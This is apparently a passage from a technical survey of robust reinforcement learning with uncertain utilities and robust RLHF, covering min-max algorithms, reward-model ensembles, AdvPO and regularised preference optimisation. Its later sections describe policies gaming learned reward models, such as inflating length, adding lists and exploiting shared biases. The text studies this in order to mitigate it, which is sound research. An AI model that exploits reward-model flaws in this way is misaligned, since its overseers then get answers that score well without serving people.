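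Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, showed how to improve a single policy in small steps instead. They rewrite a concave utility F as

F(λ) = min over z of [Σ z(s, a) λ(s, a) − F*(z)],

where z ranges over reward functions and F*, the Fenchel dual of F, depends only on z. This turns the gradient of the utility into the solution of a saddle-point problem, in which one side maximises and the other minimises. Solving it takes only estimates of ordinary returns and their gradients, so the designer does not have to estimate the whole occupancy measure.

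Zhang and colleagues prove that small steps do not get stuck at a policy that is only locally best, provided the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state. Because the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, some policy achieves a mixture of the current occupancy measure with a little of the best one. This policy has higher utility because the utility is concave, and it is close to the current policy. Any policy that falls short of the best therefore has a better one nearby, a property the researchers call hidden convexity. The gap to the best utility shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and exponentially for some more strongly curved utilities.

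Most of this theory covers environments small enough to list every state. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends it to large environments whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. The more efficient of the paper's methods reuses old trajectories (records of the states and actions in a run). Halving the error takes about four times as many trajectories, the same as for expected reward, until the error reaches a limit that depends on the class of policies.

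In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Utility*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) add an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities, but the utility stays fixed. For convex costs, they prove that the gradient converges. They also give an algorithm that converges to a global optimum when the set of possible transitions has flat faces.

### Letting the adversary choose the utility

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* does the opposite, keeping the transitions fixed and making the utility uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe each possible utility by a parameter ξ, which is a list of numbers, and solve

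**min over θ of max over ξ ∈ Ξ of f_ξ(λ_θ).**

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, λ_θ is the policy's occupancy measure, and Ξ is the uncertainty set. Since f is a cost, the signs are reversed from earlier sections, and a concave utility becomes a convex cost.

Suppose the designer of the three-state example does not know whether people want visits to the good state or even coverage. Let p be the probability of heading for the good state, and rescale both utilities to run from 0 to 1. The utility for visits is then p, and the utility for even coverage is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The set of utilities contains every weighted average of the two.

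| Probability p | Good-state utility | Coverage utility | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The max-min choice is p = 0.77, and the adversary's best reply puts a weight of 0.36 on coverage. Because the coverage utility is curved, p = 0.77 is the only optimal choice under that weighting, so ordinary training on the worst utility would find the robust policy. With linear utilities, such training might not find it, as the coin-toss example showed.

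Liu and colleagues show that the problem covers constrained reinforcement learning, in addition to fixed-utility training and reward-robust reinforcement learning, where ξ is the reward function itself.

### Constrained reinforcement learning as a special case

In constrained reinforcement learning, a policy minimises one expected cost while keeping others below fixed limits. With one limit τ, the problem takes the form

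f_ξ(λ) = C₀(λ) + ξ (C₁(λ) − τ),

where C₀ is the cost to minimise, C₁ is the limited cost, and ξ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier, the price of exceeding the limit. The adversary raises the price when the policy exceeds the limit and sets it to zero when the policy stays below. Liu and colleagues state that the two problems are equivalent if some policy stays strictly within every limit and Ξ is a closed, bounded, convex set containing an optimal multiplier.

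The set needs to extend beyond the optimal multiplier, however. Suppose a robot takes a quick, noisy route with probability x and a slow, quiet one otherwise. Its average delay is 1 − x, its average noise is x, and noise may not exceed 0.5. The best permitted policy has x = 0.5 and the optimal multiplier is 1. Now let Ξ run from 0 to a cap:

| Cap on the multiplier | Policies with the lowest worst-case cost | Average noise |
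|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Any x from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | x = 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a cap of 1, the set contains the optimal multiplier, but policies that break the limit tie with the one that respects it. With a cap below 1, breaking the limit is the better choice. Designers rarely know the optimal multiplier in advance, so they should set a high cap and check that the trained policy stays within the limit.

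The robot's designer treats delay, noise and the noise limit as known, and the adversary only enforces the limit, so the multiplier also doesn't represent doubt about what people want.

Liu and colleagues suggest representing real doubt about the utility with a ball of parameters ξ around the training value. The radius limits the change in ξ, but the same change may alter the utility a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the designer wrote f. The designer should therefore choose the radius based on how much the utility changes.

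### Using the derivative as a reward

The policy's update uses the same idea as Hazan and colleagues' method. Let c(s, a) be the derivative of the cost f_ξ with respect to λ(s, a). By the chain rule,

∇f_ξ(λ_θ) = Σ c(s, a) ∇λ_θ(s, a),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If c were a fixed table of costs, the right-hand side would be the gradient of an ordinary expected cost. The standard policy-gradient formula therefore applies:

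∇f_ξ(λ_θ) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) Σ ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ)],

where the inner sum covers every step h up to t. A step against this gradient makes actions less likely when high costs follow them. It also changes λ, so the designer has to recalculate c before the next step.

Liu and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ in their version, although their occupancy measure is normalised. Their gradient still has the correct direction, but at γ = 0.95 it is 20 times too large, which matters when the step size comes from a theorem.

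In practice, the method estimates the gradient from two batches of trajectories. The first is used to estimate λ, and hence c. The second is used to estimate the policy gradient with that c. In the error bound, the number of trajectories needed in the first batch grows with the number of state-action pairs, so the method suits small environments. With a linear cost, c is the known cost table and does not depend on λ, so this difficulty does not arise.

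### The adversary's step in a ball

The adversary can improve its choice of ξ by gradient ascent. If a step takes ξ outside Ξ, the algorithm projects it onto the nearest point in Ξ.

Liu and colleagues also give a shortcut for a ball, which is to replace the cost with its linear approximation at the centre and move to the point where that approximation is highest. If g is the gradient of the cost with respect to ξ at the centre and the ball limits the Euclidean length of the change to d, the step is d·g/‖g‖. With g = (3, 4) and d = 1, the length of g is 5, so the step is (0.6, 0.8) and the approximate cost rises by 5. If the ball instead limits each entry of the change to 1, the step is (1, 1) and the approximate cost rises by 7. When the cost is linear in ξ, the step is exact and gives the norm-ball penalties already derived for expected rewards.

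When the cost is curved, the shortcut can overshoot the maximum because it always goes to the edge of the ball. Suppose the cost at a distance t from the centre in the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5t − 5t². The slope at the centre is still 5, so the shortcut goes to t = 1, where the cost is 0. The true maximum is 1.25, at t = 0.5.

For a concave cost, Liu and colleagues bound this error by a constant times the square of the radius. In their convergence result for the shortcut, the squared gradient has a term of the same order that further training does not remove. The shortcut is therefore best for small balls or costs that are nearly linear in ξ.

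### Descent on the worst-case cost

The paper's first general algorithm, projected gradient descent-ascent, alternates between the adversary and the policy. With the policy fixed, the adversary takes several gradient steps on ξ to approach the worst utility. The policy then takes one step to reduce its cost under that utility, and the process repeats.

The policy is in effect minimising a single function, the worst-case cost

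Γ(θ) = max over ξ ∈ Ξ of f_ξ(λ_θ).

If only one ξ attains the maximum, the gradient of Γ is the policy gradient with ξ held at that worst value. The designer doesn't need to work out how the adversary would react to a small change in the policy, because moving ξ slightly away from that value has no first-order effect on the cost.

To make sure that the worst ξ is unique, Liu and colleagues assume that the cost is strongly concave in ξ. This means that it curves downwards at least as sharply as −(μ/2)‖ξ‖² for some μ > 0. The worst ξ then moves smoothly as the policy changes, and the gradient of Γ changes at a rate of at most

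L = L₁ + L₂L₃/μ.

L₁ bounds how fast the policy gradient changes with θ, L₂ bounds how fast it changes with ξ, and L₃ bounds how fast the adversary's gradient changes with θ. The policy's step size can be at most 1/L, so a small μ requires very small steps.

Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient of Γ after K rounds is at most a constant divided by (step size × K), plus errors from sampling and from stopping the adversary early. Near the edge of the allowed parameters, the length of the projected step divided by the step size replaces the length of the gradient. With a step size proportional to 1/√K, the first term shrinks as 1/√K, which is the rate the paper reports. The same inequality allows a constant step size of 1/L, for which that term would shrink as 1/K.

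The other two terms shrink only if the designer collects more trajectories and runs the adversary for longer. The theorem also guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change to the policy's parameters reduces the worst-case cost to first order. Another policy may have a much lower worst-case cost.

### When the cost is linear in the uncertain parameter

Liu and colleagues present reward-robust and constrained reinforcement learning as special cases of the problem and show that several existing algorithms for them have the same form as descent-ascent. The theorem's convergence guarantee does not cover these algorithms, because both special cases have costs that are linear in ξ, which makes μ zero.

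In the coin-toss example, gradient steps can keep overshooting the best policy. A policy takes the first action with probability x, and its worst-case cost is −min(x, 1 − x), which has a sharp corner at the best policy, x = 0.5. Suppose x = 0.45 and the step size is 0.1. The worst reward is nonzero only for the first action, so the gradient has size 1 and the policy moves to 0.55. The worst reward then switches to the second action, and the policy returns to 0.45. This repeats however long training lasts, because the gradient never gets smaller. Shorter steps bring the policy closer to 0.5 but do not remove the corner.

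Penalising the adversary for moving away from the middle of its set restores strong concavity. If ξ is the weight on the first reward, the penalty subtracts (μ/2)(ξ − 0.5)² from the cost. With μ = 0.08, this lowers any policy's worst-case cost by at most 0.01. The corner becomes a smooth curve and the theorem applies, but the constant L is 4/μ = 50, so the step can be no longer than 0.02. Halving μ would halve both the maximum error and the maximum step length.

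### A global guarantee for small, known environments

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and can list every state and action, the algorithm can update the occupancy measure λ directly. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, and the cost is convex in λ. If the cost is also concave in ξ, descent-ascent comes close to the global solution. In each round, the algorithm takes one projected gradient step in λ and one in ξ. It outputs the average of the occupancy measures from all rounds, and the designer recovers a policy from that average.

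Liu and colleagues measure the remaining error by the saddle gap,

(highest cost of the average λ over all ξ) − (lowest cost any λ achieves against the average ξ).

The second term can't exceed the best possible worst-case cost, because any λ costs at least as much against the worst ξ as against the average one. The gap therefore limits how far the policy's worst-case cost is above the best possible. With suitable step sizes, it is at most

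(D₁G₁ + D₂G₂)/√K,

where D₁ and D₂ are the diameters of the sets for λ and ξ, and G₁ and G₂ bound the lengths of the two gradients. The diameter of the first set is at most √2. If the other three constants are 1, then 10,000 rounds bring the gap below 0.025.

The theorem assumes strong concavity, but its proof uses only ordinary concavity. The result therefore also covers reward-robust and constrained problems, which the theorem about the stationary points of Γ does not. The proof also assumes that both sides update from the same starting point, whereas the algorithm as written updates the adversary first. A designer who relies on the exact bound should use simultaneous updates.

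Averaging is essential because the individual policies may keep circling the solution. Each round also solves an optimisation problem to project λ back onto the polytope. For a short list of expected rewards, the earlier linear program is simpler. The new method is more useful for curved utilities that a linear program cannot represent, such as smoothed versions of entropy.

### Why uncertain features are harder

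Uncertainty about a utility does not always give a cost that is concave in ξ. The paper's example starts from a utility that Zhang and colleagues proposed for exploration. Each state-action pair has a list of features φ(s, a), and the policy maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

Σ λ(s, a) φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ.

The smallest eigenvalue measures how well the policy covers the direction in feature space that it covers least. If one pair has features (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), the eigenvalues are the shares of time spent at the two pairs, so the best policy divides its time equally and scores 0.5.

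Liu and colleagues suppose that the features change between training and deployment. They write the features as φ = Wψ, where ψ is a fixed list of base features and W is an uncertain matrix that combines them. As with unknown weights, the uncertainty set does not protect against a feature missing from ψ.

In the example with two pairs, let W multiply the first feature by w₁ and the second by w₂. A policy that spends equal time at both pairs scores 0.5 × min(w₁², w₂²). The adversary can reduce this to 0 by removing either feature, with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). At the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.125, which is worse for the adversary than either. The cost is therefore not concave in W.

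Gradient ascent may then miss the worst case. For example, one of the utilities in Lin and colleagues' work is for imitation, and equals the negative squared distance between the policy's occupancy measure and an expert's. Suppose the share of time the expert spends in one place is uncertain, between 0 and 1, and simplify the cost to (x − ξ)², where x is the policy's share and ξ the expert's. If x = 0.7 and the adversary starts at ξ = 0.8, ascent takes it to ξ = 1, where the cost is 0.09. The worst case is at ξ = 0, where the cost is 0.49. The policy would train against the wrong utility, and a different starting point could have changed the result.

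### The proximal extragradient method

For these problems, the paper's second algorithm keeps both sides from moving far at once. In round k, it replaces the cost with

f_ξ(λ_θ) + (σ/2)‖θ − θₖ‖² − (σ/2)‖ξ − ξₖ‖²,

where θₖ and ξₖ are the values at the start of the round. The added terms, called proximal terms, penalise each side for moving away from its starting value. If σ is larger than a constant that bounds how fast the gradients change, the round's problem is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in ξ, so it has exactly one solution. The algorithm approximates that solution, takes it as the next starting point and repeats.

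Within each round, the algorithm uses extragradient steps. It takes a trial step for both sides, measures the gradients at the trial point, then goes back and takes the real step with those gradients. This reduces cycling. For example, suppose the cost is θξ, which has its solution at (0, 0), and the algorithm starts at a distance of 1 from the solution with a step size of 0.1. If both sides take ordinary gradient steps at the same time, they spiral outwards to a distance of about 145 after 1,000 steps. Extragradient steps reduce the distance to 0.007, even without the proximal terms.

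Liu and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradients of the original problem, for both sides together, shrink in proportion to log K / K after K rounds. This holds for a round chosen at random, and the algorithm returns the policy from that round.

This rate is faster per round than the 1/√K of the first algorithm, but later rounds need many more trajectories. The theorem requires the number of steps within round k to grow with log k and the number of trajectories per gradient estimate to grow with k², so the total number of trajectories is roughly proportional to K³ log K. Ignoring logarithms, reducing the bound to a tenth takes about ten times as many rounds and a thousand times as many trajectories.

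### The Minty condition

Solving each round accurately does not stop the starting points from going round in circles. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues assume the Minty condition, which says that there is a pair (θ*, ξ*) such that

⟨∇_θ f, θ − θ*⟩ − ⟨∇_ξ f, ξ − ξ*⟩ ≥ 0

for every θ and ξ. The angle brackets denote the inner product, and ∇_θ and ∇_ξ are the gradients with respect to each side. In words, the combined direction of descent for the policy and ascent for the adversary never points away from that pair. The cost θξ satisfies the condition at (0, 0), where the left-hand side is always zero.

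The imitation example fails it. With the cost (x − ξ)², the condition becomes

2(x − ξ)(x + ξ − x* − ξ*) ≥ 0.

The condition requires x* + ξ* to be at most 1 when x = 1 and ξ = 0, and at least 1 when x = 0 and ξ = 1. The sum must therefore be exactly 1, but then x = 0.3 and ξ = 0.1 give a negative value. No pair (x*, ξ*) satisfies the condition, so the theorem doesn't cover this simple case. Liu and colleagues note that various structured problems satisfy the condition, but they do not show that their problem with uncertain features does.

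The same example shows that a stationary pair can be far from robust. When x = ξ = 0.3, the cost and both gradients are zero, so the pair counts as perfectly converged, even though the adversary has settled on the utility for which the policy's cost is lowest. The policy's worst-case cost is 0.49, when the expert's share is 1, and choosing x = 0.5 would reduce it to 0.25.

The feature problem also violates a smoothness assumption that both algorithms make. With features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the smallest eigenvalue is the smaller of the two shares, which has a sharp corner where the shares are equal. The best policy lies at that corner, and optimising a smallest eigenvalue often leads to such ties.

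### The language-model experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the first algorithm on Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. The task was to give helpful answers while keeping the average harmfulness score at or below zero. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF-10k, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and safety. Two fixed models, each with about 7 billion parameters, scored the answers for helpfulness and harm.

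The cost was −R + ξC, where R is average helpfulness, C is average harmfulness and ξ is a multiplier between 0 and a cap. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to every prompt in a batch. The adversary then took ten steps, each adding 0.5C to ξ. The answers did not change during those steps, so their combined effect was to add 5C to ξ and keep the result within the allowed range. The policy then took one PPO step on the reward r − ξc, where r and c are an answer's helpfulness and harmfulness scores.

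The combined cost fell steadily and then levelled off, which suggests that training was stable. But the combined cost can fall because answers become more helpful or less harmful, or because the multiplier changes, so a stable value doesn't by itself show that the model stayed within the safety limit.

The experiment also falls outside the first theorem, because the cost is linear in the multiplier. Nor does it model the designer's doubt about the utility. The two scoring models stayed the same throughout training and evaluation, and the adversary could change only the weight on harm. If the harmfulness model had overlooked a kind of harmful answer, no choice of multiplier would have revealed it.

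### The exploration experiment

The second algorithm was tested on the feature problem, in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Each state-action pair had 20 random base features, which the matrix W combined into 10. The matrix at the centre of the uncertainty set kept only the first 10 base features. The adversary could choose any matrix within a Frobenius distance of 1.0 from it, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

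This radius is large enough to make the robust problem trivial. The central matrix has ten entries equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, so all its singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches different directions, are 1. Changing one of those entries from 1 to 0 is a change of exactly 1.0, and it makes one of the ten features zero at every state-action pair. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero for every policy. The cost is minus that eigenvalue and can never exceed zero, so every policy has the same worst-case cost of zero. With a smaller radius, the adversary could not remove a feature completely, and the worst-case cost could differ between policies.

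Liu and colleagues ran 300 rounds with five random seeds and report that the cost and both gradients decreased and then stabilised. The cost started at or below zero, so it must have ended below zero. The worst matrix would have brought it back up to zero, so the adversary had not found that matrix. The policy improved against the matrices used in training, but its true worst-case cost stayed the same.

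The experiment's settings also differ from the theorem's. The experiment used 256 trajectories for every estimate, whereas the theorem's schedule would require 90,000 times as many in the 300th round as in the first. Each trajectory had 50 steps, which leaves out about 8% of the discounted time at γ = 0.95. The proximal weight σ was 1.5, but the paper's bound on the constant that σ must exceed includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, or 8,000. That bound may be far too high, and the method may well converge under weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

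Both experiments measure whether training converges, but neither tests robustness. That would require comparing the robust policy with one trained on the original utility when the utility changes.

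## Training language models against uncertain reward models

A reward model learned from human comparisons is an estimate of what people prefer. Many different reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well, so they form a natural uncertainty set. Researchers have built such sets from several reward models, from the possible weights of one model, and from uncertainty about the comparisons. Max-min training protects against mistakes that differ across the set, but not against mistakes that all its members share.

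### How a learned reward model goes wrong

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring a, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

Those preferences are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and AI annotators about 64%.

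Even perfect labels may not be enough to produce an accurate reward model. Yan and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, in which an ideal annotator always preferred the right answer. The reward model was still far from the true reward, and the policy trained on it was also far off. They attribute this to gaps in the comparisons and disturbances in training.

Training also moves the policy towards answers unlike the ones people compared, where the data provide little information about the reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences between summaries. At the largest of three sizes, 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models predicted held-out preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard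 deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time.

### The mean and the minimum of several reward models

A set of reward models trained for the same task is called an ensemble. Suppose three reward models score two answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
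|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | −0.33 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |

A has the higher mean score, but B has the higher minimum. Selecting by the minimum avoids a bad answer if A exploits a fault in the first two models, but it passes over the better answer if the third model is the faulty one. A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, which here gives B the higher score when the multiple is above 0.083.

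Taking the minimum across reward models also requires them to share a zero point. The Bradley–Terry model does not fix one because it uses only differences between rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each comparison toward zero.

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules in the kind of experiment that produced the overoptimisation curves, where a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxy reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble differed only in the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement.

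With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The gold score never fell as n increased when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy.

The decline in gold score was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum of the five reward models' scores or penalizing their variance reduced the decline, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the required weight was 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. During training with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times when policies were trained on the mean score, but only 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests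 that policies trained on the mean found answers that some of the models overrated.

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers later looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one network with three scoring layers and reports gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, including averaging the parameters of several reward models into one.

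### When every reward model makes the same mistake

The members of each ensemble in Coste and colleagues' experiments shared a pretrained model, which limits how much they can differ. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of this kind with ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs. They chose summaries by best-of-n sampling and used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy.

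| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with different pretraining | 90% |

Separate pretraining helped, but the policies still exploited the ensembles. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case the individual reward models had the same bias as the ensemble.

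Taking the minimum can't fix errors that all the reward models share. If all three models in the earlier example overrate lists by 5 points, rewriting A as a list raises its minimum from 1 to 6 and makes it beat B. In max-min terms, the true reward lies outside the set. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall than the other rules and that the mean was usually the best or close to it, although the differences were small.

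Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a shared error limits an ensemble. If J judges have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 and a hundred are worth 1.98. In one of their audits, four real reward models were worth about 1.5.

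Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the error they all share. If every judge overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab therefore argue for an external check on quality. A stronger judge is an imperfect check, because its random errors look like an error shared by all the other judges. Two checks with independent errors would solve that problem, but on open-ended prompts, the rank correlation between the two held-out judges Afrin and Shihab tried was −0.21.

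They also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 grade-school mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, the mean of the judges' scores for 10.0%, and the minimum for 10.8%. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. No rule was reliably better than the mean, but the model that wrote the answers was weak and only 3% of them were correct, so small differences would be hard to detect.

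Ensembles are still useful. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that they reduce reward hacking, and Afrin and Shihab found that five judges chose better answers than one. But reducing the error that ensemble members share requires changing the models or the data. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each reward from a small number of non-negative hidden factors, which is meant to suppress biases towards length or style. They report much less overoptimisation than with strong baselines. However, if the annotators themselves favour long answers, the comparisons contain no evidence that this preference is a mistake.

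### A confidence region around one reward model

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest measuring how far an answer is from the preference data, because reward models can agree on an unfamiliar answer and all be wrong. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, a method that does this with a single reward model.

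A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the embedding e, and its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum φ·e. AdvPO keeps the embedding fixed and treats the weights as uncertain. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoid around the learned weights φ̂:

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b².

The matrix M is the sum of eeᵀ over all answers in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The set is therefore narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in the others. The number b determines the set's overall size.

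AdvPO measures the policy against reference answers, such as good answers written by people. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's worst-case advantage over the references is

φ̂·g − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO maximises this minus the usual KL penalty. Subtracting the reference answers' reward also removes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley–Terry model leaves in each prompt's rewards.

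Suppose the embedding has two entries, M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and b = 1. The penalty is 0.1 for moving the average embedding by 1 in the first direction and 1 for moving it by 1 in the second. Suppose also that the policy gives two answers equally often, and their embeddings differ from the reference by (1, 1) and (1, −1). Penalising each answer separately gives an average penalty of about 1.0, whereas AdvPO subtracts only 0.1 because the average difference is (1, 0). No single choice of weights can make the second entry lower the reward of both answers, because it has opposite signs in the two differences. Separate penalties ignore this and are too cautious, just as separate bounds on each state's reward made the delivery robot too cautious.

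Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a policy and reward model of 7 billion parameters each. Ordinary PPO training eventually lowered the gold score, while AdvPO kept it high. They then trained on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO's answers won and lost; the rest were ties. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small number of added weights.

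| Opponent | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 18.0 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 39.0 |
| Same uncertainty estimate, penalty on each answer | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67.0 | 30.0 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models, penalty on each answer | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77.0 | 20.0 |
| Five LoRA reward models, penalty on each answer | 65.5 | 19.0 | 84.0 | 16.0 |
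| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74.0 | 17.0 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but much of its success on summaries came from the reference answers. Its lead over PPO there shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too. In dialogue, where the reference answers were of mixed quality, they made little difference to AdvPO's lead.

The region contains the true reward only under strong assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, and the method drops a constant error term from the bound. The method also cannot distinguish answers with the same embedding. A penalty on unfamiliar answers might miss the bias towards lists, because the preference data already contained plenty of lists.

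*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n sampling. A second network learns to predict internal features of the reward model, and a large prediction error marks an answer as unfamiliar and lowers its score. This held up better at large n than using the reward alone. A version that did not use the reward model's features generally did no better than the reward alone.

### Mixing the expected and the worst-case reward

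Yan and colleagues argue that training on the minimum alone is too cautious and depends too much on the choice of set. Their reward-robust RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) maximises

λ × (score under a nominal reward) + (1 − λ) × (worst score in the set).

The nominal reward is the designer's best single estimate. If model 1 gives the nominal reward in the example with three models, answer A scores 1 + 8λ and answer B scores 4 + 2λ, so the rule chooses B when λ is below 0.5 and A when it is above.

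The reward model has five scoring heads on one shared network. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation serves as the nominal reward. The policy and the reward model both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After 800 training steps, average accuracy across the benchmarks was higher than with standard training by 2.42% at λ = 0.4 and 2.03% at λ = 0.6. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99% and 1.40%, respectively.

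In a separate test, training on the lowest of the five rewards beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Yan and colleagues suggest that overrating a bad answer does more harm than underrating a good one, because most prompts have several good answers and the policy can find another.

They also argue that the minimum is safer when the rewards are little better than noise, because it varies less than a single head's reward and so moves the policy less. This argument supports averaging at least as well, since the minimum of five independent standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.67 and their mean has one of 0.45. The direct comparison is more useful evidence, because a mixture with λ = 0.6 beat the mean on most of the benchmarks that training noticeably affected. But those benchmarks mainly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they only indirectly test whether the policy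 exploited its reward model.

### The supervised loss as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary choose any reward in a broad class but charge it for contradicting the comparisons. Their problem is

max over π of min over r of η E[r(a) − r(a₀) − β KL(π‖π₀)] + L(r).

Here a is an answer from the policy, a₀ is an answer from a baseline such as the preferred answers in the data, and L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when r fits the comparisons badly. The set has no fixed boundary. Where the comparisons barely constrain r, the adversary can lower the policy's reward while barely increasing L(r).

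The problem looks hard to solve for a language model, but it reduces to a simple training loss. Under suitable conditions the order of the maximum and minimum can change. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z. Solving the same equation for the reward gives r(a₀) = β log(π(a₀)/π₀(a₀)) + β log Z. Subtracting this from β log Z cancels Z, and the part that depends on the policy is −β log π(a₀). The training loss is therefore

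L(β log(π/π₀)) − ηβ E[log π(a₀)].

The first term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation.

An example from the paper shows what the second term does. Answers a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The only comparison prefers a to b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability and a does not, so a policy that chooses a and c equally often minimizes it. That policy's average true reward is 0.5, lower than the reference policy's 0.675. The supervised loss falls as the probability of a rises, so minimizing the combined loss puts all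 the probability on a.

The researchers prove that the policy's shortfall against any policy that the comparisons cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. But the bound includes the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the bound exceeds the full reward range even with a million comparisons. The practical support comes from experiments on two series of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, in which adding the supervised loss consistently beat DPO alone, including on standard chat benchmarks.

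*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a separate reward model to be pessimistic, then trains the policy on it using PPO without a KL penalty. On summarisation, the policy's summaries won 57.2% of comparisons against PPO with a KL penalty, 62.0% against regularised preference optimisation and 51.2% against DPO. The DPO result is close to a tie, since its standard error is 1.2 points over two runs.

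### Doubt about the comparisons

Distributionally robust preference optimisation trains against the worst distribution within some distance of the preference data. Several versions appeared in 2025, differing in what the adversary may change.

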